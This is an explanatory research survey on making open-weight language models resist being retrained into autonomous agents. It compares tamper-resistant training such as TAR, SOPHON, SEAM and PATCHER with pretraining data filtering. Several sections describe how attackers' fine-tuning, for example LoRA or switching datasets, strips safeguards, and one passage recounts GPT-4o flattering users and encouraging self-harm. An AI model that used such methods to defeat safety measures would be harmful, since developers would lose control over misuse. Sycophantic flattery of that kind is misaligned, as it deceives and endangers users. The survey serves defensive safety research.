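# Open-weight models designed to resist being trained into autonomous agents

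## What it takes to turn a released model into an agent, and what a safeguard would have to do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and train it further. The best-known examples are language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers mostly release them as chat models that answer questions. An agent pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions, such as running a search or editing a file, and reacting to the results. Agentic training, the further training of a released model to make it a better agent, is now routine, and much of the method is public. If a developer is willing to publish the chat model but not the agent, can it do anything before release to make agentic training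 expensive or ineffective?

A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. The company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month. A developer can ship content filters alongside the weights, but users can trivially switch them off. Access rules cannot apply to weights that everyone already has, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights, or in the form in which the developer publishes them.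 Here, a safeguard means any property that a developer gives a model before release to limit what others can make it do afterwards.

### From raw text to agent

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a massive, varied body of text. After each batch, an algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the prediction error, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. Post-training uses a far smaller and narrower dataset to make the model follow instructions and hold a conversation. Many developers now add a stage between the two called mid-training, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Mid-training typically uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. According to *ReMiT*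 (2026), the mixture shifts from general web text towards code, science and worked reasoning, while the size of the weight updates falls to nearly zero. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists handling longer inputs as an ability that developers build at this stage. Agents need this ability because every action and result lengthens the text that the model has to keep track of. Mid-training is also a convenient stage for training a model on large numbers of agent runs, so a model released for chat may already have considerable agent skill.

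A language model only writes text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that reads the text, runs any tool call in it, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. *SWE-MeM* (2026), a study of long-running coding agents, uses a scaffold called OpenHands. Putting a chat model into a scaffold produces an agent without any training, though often a poor one.

Improvement usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. For agents, the examples are trajectories, which are records of whole runs, including the instructions, actions, tool results and final answer. They commonly come from a stronger model, called the teacher. *WorkFactory* (2026) used GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight model, to work through 112,686 professional tasks, then trained three other models on a selection of the runs. Such training raises the probability of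 each token the teacher wrote, given everything before it in the run. Text returned by tools serves only as context. *WorkFactory* also excludes the tokens of failed tool calls from the training target, so that the model being trained does not learn to repeat them. Such training does not require a large data budget. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) puts the price of synthetic tool-use conversations written by an open model at about 1.5 cents each, or $75 for 5,000.

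Imitation teaches the model the format of actions and some basic habits, and reinforcement learning then improves on them with feedback. *CODESKILL* (2026) describes these two roles for a small model that manages skills for a separate coding model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something checks the result (for code, a test suite is enough), and training adjusts the weights to make higher-reward attempts more likely. In *SWE-MeM*, the models first imitated 8,728 examples drawn from 5,867 problems. During reinforcement learning, they made eight attempts at each problem, with up to 150 steps per attempt.

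*Glasseek* (2026) reports the compute used to turn Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, into a search agent. Supervised fine-tuning took about 240 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Reinforcement learning took about 1,536, for 100 updates that each used 16 prompts with eight attempts per prompt. The total of about 1,776 GPU-hours would cost roughly $4,400 at an illustrative rental price of $2.50 an hour, before counting data, failed experiments and salaries. A small company or a determined individual can afford that, but this is a single, small model, and larger ones cost more.

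### Why anyone wants a model that stays a tool

Proposals for capable AI systems that do not act on their own predate today's language models. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general AI could develop as a growing pool of task-focused services, including the service of developing new services. Agents would be one class of product among many, and society could have most of the benefits without building a single autonomous system to deliver them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, went further and proposed a "Scientist AI" that is non-agentic by design. One component generates theories that explain observed data, and another estimates the probability that a given answer is true. They break agency down into intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree.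 They argue that dangerous agency needs all three, and their design removes goal-directedness and restricts affordances to outputting probabilities.

Neither proposal is about open release, and both acknowledge ways people could still get agents. Drexler grants that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that no sharp line separates agents from non-agents. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having an external program carry out the answers. The formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) covers goals that might arise inside the predictor during training, but not deliberate human misuse. The guardrail that vets outputs is part of a deployment layer around the predictor, which someone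 who holds the weights could leave out. Both proposals give reasons to want AI that stays a tool, but neither offers a method for keeping published weights from being turned into agents.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the standing objection that agents beat tools both economically and in intelligence. The economic argument is about bottlenecks. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the rest can at most double its speed, so the pressure to remove the human grows as the AI gets better. The argument about intelligence is that a system that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult will tend to give better answers than one that cannot. An agent can also always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it should at least match one once it has enough experience to learn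 when acting does not help. These arguments establish a strong incentive to build agents, but not how large an obstacle that incentive would overcome. They also suggest that most people retraining open-weight models into agents will be ordinary developers who want a better product.

### The contest and its price

The developer acts once, before release, and cannot patch copies that have already been downloaded. Whoever retrains the model (called the attacker in the literature, whatever their motives) acts afterwards with the weights in hand. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with full control over the data, the training objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. An adaptive attacker also studies the published safeguard and chooses a method and budget to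 suit. If an attempt fails, the attacker loses only the compute and can start again from the original weights. The paper repeats advice from earlier work on attacks against neural networks that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

With enough data and training, Casper and colleagues concede, people can undo the safeguards of any model, and practical methods can only hope to make tampering "sufficiently onerous". That turns the question into one of price, and a ratio captures it. Let C₀(p) be the lowest cost of reaching agent performance p from the model without a safeguard, and C₁(p) the lowest cost of reaching the same performance from the safeguarded version. The cost multiplier is

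M(p) = C₁(p) / C₀(p).

A multiplier of 1 means the safeguard does nothing. The costs include data and labour as well as compute. The multiplier may differ between a mediocre agent and a very good one. Testers will overestimate it if their attack on the safeguarded model is weaker than one a real attacker would find, because C₁ is the cost of the cheapest attack.

The multiplier also has a ceiling, because an attacker can instead train a comparable model from scratch, using compute F, and then turn that into an agent using C₀(p). The attacker never needs more than F + C₀(p), so the largest multiplier a safeguard can impose is 1 + F/C₀(p). With the *Glasseek* figure of 1,776 GPU-hours for C₀ and a purely illustrative 500,000 GPU-hours to train a comparable nine-billion-weight model, the ceiling is about 280. F is out of reach for most people. The International AI Safety Report, quoted at the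 start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), calls such models "prohibitively expensive for most actors to develop independently". But if another developer publishes an equally good model with no safeguard, the attacker can skip F and the effective multiplier drops to about 1.

A safeguard's effect depends on which part of the pipeline it slows down. In the *Glasseek* budget, reinforcement learning accounts for 86 per cent of the GPU-hours. A safeguard that made imitation alone take ten times as many GPU-hours would raise the total by a factor of only 2.2, while one that did the same to reinforcement learning would raise it by a factor of 8.8. The effect also depends on how much the training costs without a safeguard. Casper and colleagues warn that even where models resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, running the attack may take minutes and cost tens of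 dollars. Agentic training costs more to begin with, so the same multiplier is a larger deterrent in dollars.

### What a safeguard must do, and whether anyone has tried

A safeguard has to make the released model resist agentic training while keeping it useful and still open to ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning matters because people download open weights largely to adapt them to a language, a company's documents or a medical specialty. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but meeting all three is hard because agent trajectories are mostly harmless text. A defence against harmful answers can be built around a set of harmful examples, whereas the trajectory of an agent fixing a bug consists largely of the reading, reasoning and coding that the developer wants to preserve.

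Researchers disagree about the best response. Some favour tamper-resistant training, which aims to prevent later weight changes from restoring a blocked behaviour. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes two examples: TAR, which simulates attacks during the developer's own training, and SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Others would keep the skill out of the released weights altogether. Data filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, removes chosen material before the model trains on it. A related idea is to confine the skill to a part of the model that the developer removes before release. Both differ from unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose some knowledge or skill and so leaves it open to a relearning attack, which is fine-tuning meant to bring the knowledge or skill back. Sceptics expect every safeguard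 in released weights to fail, because nothing enforces it after release. These camps overlap, as Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien are lead authors on both *Deep Ignorance* and the paper in which they concede that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard.

A search of the published work found no safeguard built specifically against agentic training, and no test of an existing method against the full sequence of trajectory imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The search may have missed one, and it did not cover defences aimed at reinforcement learning alone. Zloczower and colleagues survey fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning, twelve of them published since 2025. Their developers typically evaluated them against a fixed run of supervised fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for tampering, covers more kinds of attack, including small trainable add-ons to the weights,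 poisoned data and direct manipulation of the model's internal activations, but it measures whether the model becomes unsafe, not whether it becomes a better agent. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has addressed tamper-resistant protection against simply giving a model search tools.

Tests of these defences involve far less training than it takes to turn a model into an agent. In the experiments of Zloczower and colleagues, which are tougher than most, the attacker trains on 9,000 pairs of harmful prompts and responses, and general ability is measured by accuracy on 600 questions from standard benchmarks. The *Glasseek* recipe trains on sequences of up to 131,072 tokens and then has the model learn from 12,800 of its own attempts. A defence that fails the shorter test would probably also fail against the longer training, but passing the test does not show whether a defence can resist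 training on trajectories that contain no harmful content.

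## The case for training the weights to resist

The result of gradient training depends partly on the starting weights, which the developer of an open-weight model chooses. Supporters of tamper-resistant training want to use this to make later training fail. Before release, the developer simulates the training an attacker would do, checks how the attacked model turns out, and adjusts the original weights until the simulated training fails. If the simulation is realistic enough, real training should fail too. Every attacker then has to work to get round a defence that the developer built only once.

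In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) add a legal reason to try building such safeguards. Tort law obliges developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a developer whose model anyone can easily customise to do critical harm may fall short of that standard. They accept that attackers can eventually get past the safeguards, and they exclude attackers willing to use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute. Their claim is therefore that the safeguards increase the resources an attack requires.

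The technique comes from meta-learning. One meta-learning method, MAML, searches for starting weights from which a few steps of training on a new task give good results. It runs those steps within the developer's own training, measures how well the trained copy does, and uses the result to improve the starting weights. Tamper-resistant training uses the same nested structure to search for starting weights from which training on the blocked task goes badly.

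### Weights from which a new task is hard to learn

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed this for language models in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), aiming to make harmful uses more difficult. They worked with BERT-style models, an older type that reads a whole passage at once instead of writing text token by token. Their method, MLAC, simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the original weights if the attacked copy has learned the harmful task. The penalty is the attacker's training loss with its sign flipped, a choice that caused problems for later researchers.

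Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, took the idea to image models and set a demanding target. The protected model should still do its original job, and fine-tuning it for a restricted task should cost at least about as much as training a fresh model for that task. In the terms used earlier, they were aiming for the ceiling of the cost multiplier. They look for weights θ that minimise

−E[L(φ(θ); restricted data)] + μ · L(θ; original data).

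L is the prediction loss, φ is a fine-tuning procedure drawn from a set of plausible ones, and μ sets the weight given to the original task. The minus sign means that a high loss after fine-tuning counts as success. SOPHON estimates the left-hand term by simulating 50 steps of fine-tuning on a copy of the model, with randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes, and scoring the copy after every step. It alternates these rounds with ordinary training on the original data.

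Flipping the sign of the usual loss makes this unstable. If the model gives the correct label probability p, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the model's raw score for that label has size 1 − p. The gradient therefore grows as the prediction gets worse, and training never settles. Deng and colleagues instead minimise −log(1 − p), whose gradient has size p and shrinks towards zero as the prediction becomes wrong. They also offer a loss that pushes the output towards equal probability for every label. This second loss suppresses every classification of the restricted images, whereas the first suppresses one particular classification.

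In SOPHON's main experiment, the model had learned to classify ImageNette, a ten-class set of photographs, and the restricted task was classifying CIFAR-10, another ten-class image set. The developer and the attacker each had half of the CIFAR-10 training data. After 5,000 iterations of fine-tuning, the original, unprotected model reached about 85 per cent accuracy when the attacker updated all its weights, and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7 per cent. The SOPHON model reached between 10.4 and 15.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. The protection lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6 to 96.2 per cent. On a restricted face-generation task, a protected image generator also ended with a higher error than one trained from scratch.

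The attack ran for a hundred times as many steps as SOPHON's simulation, so the resistance extended well beyond the fine-tuning that had been simulated. But training a small image classifier from scratch takes little compute. In this experiment it took 5,000 iterations, the same as the attack, so the attacker could give up on the protected model without losing much. Training a language model from scratch takes enormously more compute than fine-tuning one, so the safeguard has to withstand far more fine-tuning before the attacker would prefer to start over.

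### One TAR update, step by step

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is Tamirisa and colleagues' version for present-day chat models. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta, mainly to block knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They first add an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) on text about the blocked subject. This lowers its score on test questions to roughly chance, but fine-tuning easily undoes the safeguard. Tamper-resistance training then repeats the following update 750 times.

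1. It copies the current weights θ, so that the simulated attack leaves the originals alone.
2. It fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on batches of 64 examples. For biology, it draws on six simulated attackers, which differ in learning rate and data. Some train on biology from the start, while others begin with harmless text and switch to biology partway through.
3. At intervals along the attack, for instance every four steps, it tests the copy on a held-out batch of blocked text. The score is the entropy of the copy's predictions, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. High entropy means that the copy has no idea what comes next.
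4. It works out how the copy's weights would have to change to raise that entropy, and takes this as the direction in which to change the originals. Strictly, it should trace the effect of the originals through all 64 attack steps. That is impractical with billions of weights, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed displacement added to θ.
5. It tests the original weights on ordinary text. This retain loss is the usual prediction loss plus a penalty for letting the internal activations drift away from those the model had before tamper-resistance training.
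6. It adds the two gradients, changes the original weights, and throws the attacked copy away.

The overall objective is to minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); blocked data)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; ordinary data),

where L_TR is the negative entropy from step 3 and the two λs set the balance. For the biology model, λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1.

Tamirisa and colleagues replaced MLAC's flipped training loss with entropy because the flipped loss protected only the start of the attack. It produced weights that made the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered and trained normally. With entropy, the loss eventually stayed high along the whole simulated attack. Scoring several points on one attack also saves compute, since each point serves as a separate attack of a different length.

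### How long TAR's protection lasts

The main test used WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to weapons development. The unprotected model answered 70.5 per cent of the biology questions correctly. The TAR model answered 28.1 per cent correctly before any attack and averaged 35.2 per cent after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of which used settings outside the simulation. Every other method in the comparison averaged at least 61 per cent. On chemistry and cybersecurity, the TAR model averaged 27.1 and 28.6 per cent after attack, compared with 47.8 and 46.4 per cent for the unprotected model.

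Those averages are less reassuring if the attacker can choose the method, because only one has to work. In the biology tests, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30 per cent or below, but six left it above 50. Those six used a very low learning rate, a learning rate that repeatedly fell and restarted, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. The two LoRA attacks reached 68 and 62 per cent, and LoRA is a standard way to fine-tune on modest hardware. Tamirisa and colleagues expect developers to patch such gaps by adding the successful attack to the simulation. When they did this with the attack that mixes harmless and biological data, the accuracy it reached fell from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent.

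Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues also reduced their claim about how long the protection lasts. In the 2024 preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the third version's abstract said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and the paper reported 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The abstract of the 2025 conference version says "hundreds", and its 26 attacks ran for 500 steps. Between the two versions, outside researchers found that the result of a 1,000-step attack depended on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a software library that overrode their random seeds, so that the test attacks reused orderings the model had already met in the simulated attacks during its training. With the seeds corrected, the attacker's loss stays on a plateau for about 500 steps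 and then varies from run to run, so the conference figures are the ones to use.

Even those figures are incomplete without the batch size, since 500 steps of 64 examples amount to 32,000 examples. When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attack from eight steps to 64, the plateau grew longer with each increase, so a developer can get more resistance by using more compute.

TAR also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the blocked subject, by 10.6 percentage points on average. With a weaker setting of λ_TR, the biology model kept more of its general ability but revealed more of the blocked knowledge after attacks. TAR was much less effective at protecting a behaviour than a body of knowledge. For refusals, step 3 scores whether the attacked copy still ranks a refusal above a harmful answer. After five attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the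 time (the running text gives 61.7), compared with 72.5 per cent for the model with ordinary refusal training. Before any attack, the TAR model complied with more harmful requests than the other model, 31.4 per cent against 14.7.

### Four kinds of loss and two ways to fail

Simulating the attacker is one of several ways to build resistance. Zloczower and colleagues reduce the fifteen defences they survey to four loss templates. Each starts from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which trains the model to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones properly. In the table, L_c is the loss on general abilities and L_h is the loss on harmful answers. The other symbols, except θ and those explained below, are coefficients that balance the terms.

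| Template | Loss to minimise | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ) | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, AntiDote, LoX (by analogy) |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − β · L_h(θ) + α · R_purge(θ) | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′) | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM, SDD |

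A robust-basin defence trains the model to stay safe under the worst small disturbance δ. Vaccine applies the disturbance to the activations, and VAA applies it to the weights. This takes little compute because it needs no simulated fine-tuning run, but it protects only against changes of about the size the developer allowed for. Information removal tries to erase the harmful information that an attacker's fine-tuning could build on. RepNoise, the main example, pushes the activations that harmful answers produce towards random noise (the R_purge term), so that the gradient an attacker follows should carry little useful signal.

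In the look-ahead template, θ′ is the model after a simulated attack, and R penalises whatever the developer does not want in that model. SOPHON's objective has this form, although SOPHON is not among the fifteen. Booster simulates one harmful step and penalises the improvement it brings, while TAR simulates 64 steps. A different strategy is to make θ′ a model that no longer works, rather than one that still refuses or still lacks the knowledge.

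CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. Someone who fine-tunes the released weights on harmful data should end up with a model that is bad at everything. The reasoning is that an attacker wants a model that is both harmful and competent, so removing the competence defeats the attacker's purpose as effectively as blocking the harm would.

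SEAM gets there without a simulation. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on benign ones. A small harmful step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_h, and to a first approximation the benign loss becomes

L_b(θ − ηg_h) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_h · g_b).

Harmful training also improves benign performance when the product of the two gradients is positive, meaning they point in similar directions, and worsens it when they point in opposite directions and the product is negative. SEAM therefore adds the cosine similarity of the gradients to the loss, and minimising it pushes them towards opposite directions. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, the full loss also contains a term that raises the harmful loss directly and one that keeps the model usable by training refusals.

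SDD works only through its training data, which pairs harmful prompts with fluent, harmless answers about something else. An attacker has to train the model out of answering this way, and doing so is meant to damage its general ability to follow instructions.

TAR also has some of this character. When its safeguard survives an attack, the attacked model's general knowledge is also poor. Tamirisa and colleagues do not consider this a fault, because preserving general ability after tampering is the attacker's problem.

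All these losses describe the model at or near the released weights. SEAM's approximation, for example, holds for a small step, and the gradients may align again once the weights have moved. Zloczower and colleagues later attacked six of the defences, including CTRAP and SDD, and harmfulness was higher after training than at release in all 72 runs.

### Longer simulations that cost less

If simulated attacks are too short, the natural fix is to lengthen them. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which does this by reusing each attack many times.

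PATCHER alternates between attacking and defending. In the attack stage, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, called the attack vector δ. In the defence stage, it freezes δ and trains the original weights for 1,000 steps to minimise

α · L(θ + δ; safe data) + (1 − α) · L(θ; safe data).

The safe data pairs harmful prompts with refusals, and α is 0.5, so the model learns to refuse both with and without the attack added. Over 15 rounds, PATCHER runs 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps. TAR runs 48,000 attack steps for 750 updates, although the steps are not the same size. The formula resembles a robust-basin loss, except that δ comes from a real fine-tuning run instead of being a bounded disturbance.

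The mathematical argument for this concerns how far PATCHER's training direction strays from the exact one, which would take full account of the real attack. Suppose the simulated attack runs for T_train steps and the real one for T_test, with T_train no larger. Then the relative error is at most about

η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)],

where η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ bound how quickly the gradients on harmful and safe data can change, and G bounds the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the second part. Reusing δ for k steps adds an error proportional to η² · k, which is small if the learning rate is. But the first part grows with the length of the real attack, however faithful the simulation. The argument also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the developer, and that the weights stay in a region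 where the loss changes smoothly.

In the main experiments, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the AdvBench test set that the attacked model fulfilled, with one column for each source of harmful training data.

| Defence before release | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
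|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER's simulated attacks also used BeaverTails data, though different examples, and it defends well against attacks that use that data. The headline reductions of 67.5, 53.4 and 54.8 per cent, relative to refusal training alone, all come from BeaverTails attacks, measured on three sets of test prompts. When the attacker switches to Toxic-DPO, the success rate on AdvBench rises to 71.4 per cent, less than five points below refusal training alone, whose own results varied by about six points between random seeds. The gap was wider on the other two test sets (57.3 against 71.1 per cent, and 15.7 against 25.2), so some protection carries over. But an attacker who picks different data can remove most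 of the benefit on at least one measure.

The TAR row looks terrible, but it is stronger evidence about refusals than about TAR's main use. The PATCHER paper tested TAR on a much smaller model and on a kind of behaviour where TAR's own results were already modest.

Lengthening PATCHER's simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 helped a lot, but further steps helped less, possibly because the real attack's data had by then taken the model in a different direction from the simulation. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as plain refusal training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors. The defended model still learned school maths from the harmless part of the attack data, so the safeguard had not blocked fine-tuning in general.

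### The same objective with agent skills as the target

Nothing in the look-ahead template restricts it to harmful text. To aim it at agency, a developer would look for weights that minimise

λ_block · E[L_block(attack(θ); trajectories)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; chat and plain coding).

The blocked data would be agent trajectories, and the retained data would be ordinary conversation and coding questions answered in a single reply. The simulated attack would train the model on long, many-turn agentic runs, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

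SOPHON is a closer precedent than TAR in one respect, because it stopped a model from learning a new task. Its image classifier had never learned CIFAR-10, whereas Llama already knew the biology before TAR was applied, so the attacker was recovering that knowledge. A chat model with few agent skills is in a similar position to the classifier, although it already has much of what an agent needs, such as the ability to read instructions and write code. If the developer used agent trajectories in mid-training, the model also has agent skills to suppress and would need an initial safeguard like TAR's first phase. TAR and related methods train against changes to the weights, so they would not stop someone from putting the unmodified chat model in a scaffold.

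The developer must then decide how the model should behave after a failed attack. TAR's entropy score would make the attacked copy unable to predict what comes next in a trajectory. A gentler target, modeled on refusals, is a copy that still prefers to explain in words how to do a task when the trajectory calls for a tool. This leaves coding ability intact, but it protects only a habit, and TAR protected habits poorly. PATCHER protected them much better as long as the attacker's data resembled its own. Agent data varies a great deal in its tools, command formats and tasks, so a developer would have to simulate many kinds, and an attacker could still convert the trajectories to a format the developer left out.

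The compute needed depends on which part of agentic training goes into the inner loop. TAR's 750 updates, with 64 attack steps of 64 examples each, process about 3.1 million examples. If every example were 256 tokens long, the maximum for some of the biology data, the total would be about 0.8 billion tokens. If every example were instead a trajectory at the 131,072-token limit of the *Glasseek* recipe, the total would be about 400 billion. For a nine-billion-weight model, a standard estimate of six operations per weight per token gives around 15,000 GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations a second. A large developer could afford that, though it excludes the extra compute needed to handle such long inputs.

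Running the *Glasseek* recipe's 1,536 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning afresh for each of TAR's 750 updates, however, would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours, more than double the illustrative 500,000 for training a comparable model from scratch. If reuse cut the number of full attacks to fifteen, as many as PATCHER has rounds, they would take about 26,600 GPU-hours, or $67,000 at $2.50 an hour, plus the defence training itself. It is unclear whether reuse would work for reinforcement learning, because PATCHER's derivation assumes that the attacker trains on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data, which changes as the model does.

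The overlap between blocked and retained data may be a harder problem than compute. In TAR's experiments, the blocked biology text and the general questions were about different subjects, and general accuracy still fell. A bug-fixing trajectory is mostly the same kind of text as the retained coding data, so an entropy score over the whole trajectory would push the attacked model towards random guesses about ordinary code, while the retain loss trains the original model to predict such code well. The developer could restrict the score to the tokens where the agent chooses a tool or decides whether to continue. Deng and colleagues' two losses for images offer the same choice between suppressing one use of the data and suppressing all of them. But those decision tokens are a small share of the text, and the longer stretches of reading and coding around them would remain as easy to learn as before.

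The overlap between agentic and ordinary coding skills is also a problem for the self-destructing methods. Learning to fix bugs over many steps probably also improves single-answer coding, so the gradients for the two tasks would tend to point the same way at the start. SEAM would have to make them point in opposite directions without hurting the coding ability it is meant to preserve. An attacker could add ordinary coding examples to the trajectories, as many training mixtures already do, and repair the damage during the same run.

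Tamirisa and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. Their retained data contained a significant amount of material from the blocked subject, which made it possible to extract the blocked knowledge through prompts alone. They cleaned the data and retrained. To do the same for agent skills, developers would have to decide how many steps of reading, editing and testing turn a coding example into a trajectory.

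The same boundary would affect people who fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. TAR allows some of this fine-tuning. Training on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions by five points and brought back little of the blocked biology. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that harmless users must keep blocked material out of their data or risk a model that performs badly. A company can easily keep weapons biology out of its training set, but if it wants a better coding assistant, it may well train the model on records of its engineers reading files, running tests and correcting their work, and those records closely resemble agent trajectories.

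## The case for leaving agent data out of training

Data filtering keeps a skill out of the model, whereas tamper-resistant training has to suppress a skill that the model already has or could easily pick up. Fine-tuning can quickly recover knowledge that a safeguard has only suppressed. If the model never learned the skill, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning, which takes suitable data and enough training to learn from it. Filtering also doesn't rely on simulated attacks, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing a learning rate or type of fine-tuning that the developer failed to simulate.

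Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford news item that the model he and his co-authors trained this way "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", but their results support a weaker claim.

### Training a model without the biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens were a mid-training stage with more specialist material. The models differed only in how their data was filtered, so any differences in their knowledge came from the filter. The filter targeted knowledge close to bioweapons development, which the team measured with the WMDP biology questions that Tamirisa and colleagues also used for TAR.

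Their filter works in two stages. A language model listed about 6,000 terms from 24,453 documents on the blocked subject, and a program searches every training document for them. More than 90 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training set. The rest go to a small classifier, which uses context to determine whether a document is about the subject or only mentions a pathogen in passing. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used 0.83 per cent of the compute used to train the model.

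A stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list caught, or 8.4 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of mid-training documents. A milder filter used the classifier in mid-training and removed about 5 per cent of the documents there. With either filter, the models scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the list of options. The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities, although a blog post by O'Brien and colleagues mentions a slight drop in general knowledge with the stricter filter.

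They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the blocked papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Some attacks updated all the weights and others used LoRA. Scores on the biology questions rose, but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to scramble the model's activations when the blocked subject comes up, failed after much less fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. So people who fine-tune a filtered model for harmless purposes are unlikely to undo the safeguard by accident.

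The attack was small, using about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues describe their aim as "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness" and expect attackers to be limited mainly by a shortage of good data rather than computing power.

Filtering did little to stop the models from using facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of blocked papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no defence in the study held when the attacker both supplied the abstracts and fine-tuned the model.

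A model trained without agent data would have the same weakness, because a scaffold can put tool descriptions and a few worked examples in the prompt, and a good chat model can follow them. But while an abstract can contain the whole answer to a biology question, a short prompt may not convey how to notice, 40 steps into a task, that an early assumption was wrong. If that skill takes practice, filtering could still limit how good an agent someone can build with a prompt alone.

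### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data much more finely, at the level of individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained on educational web pages.

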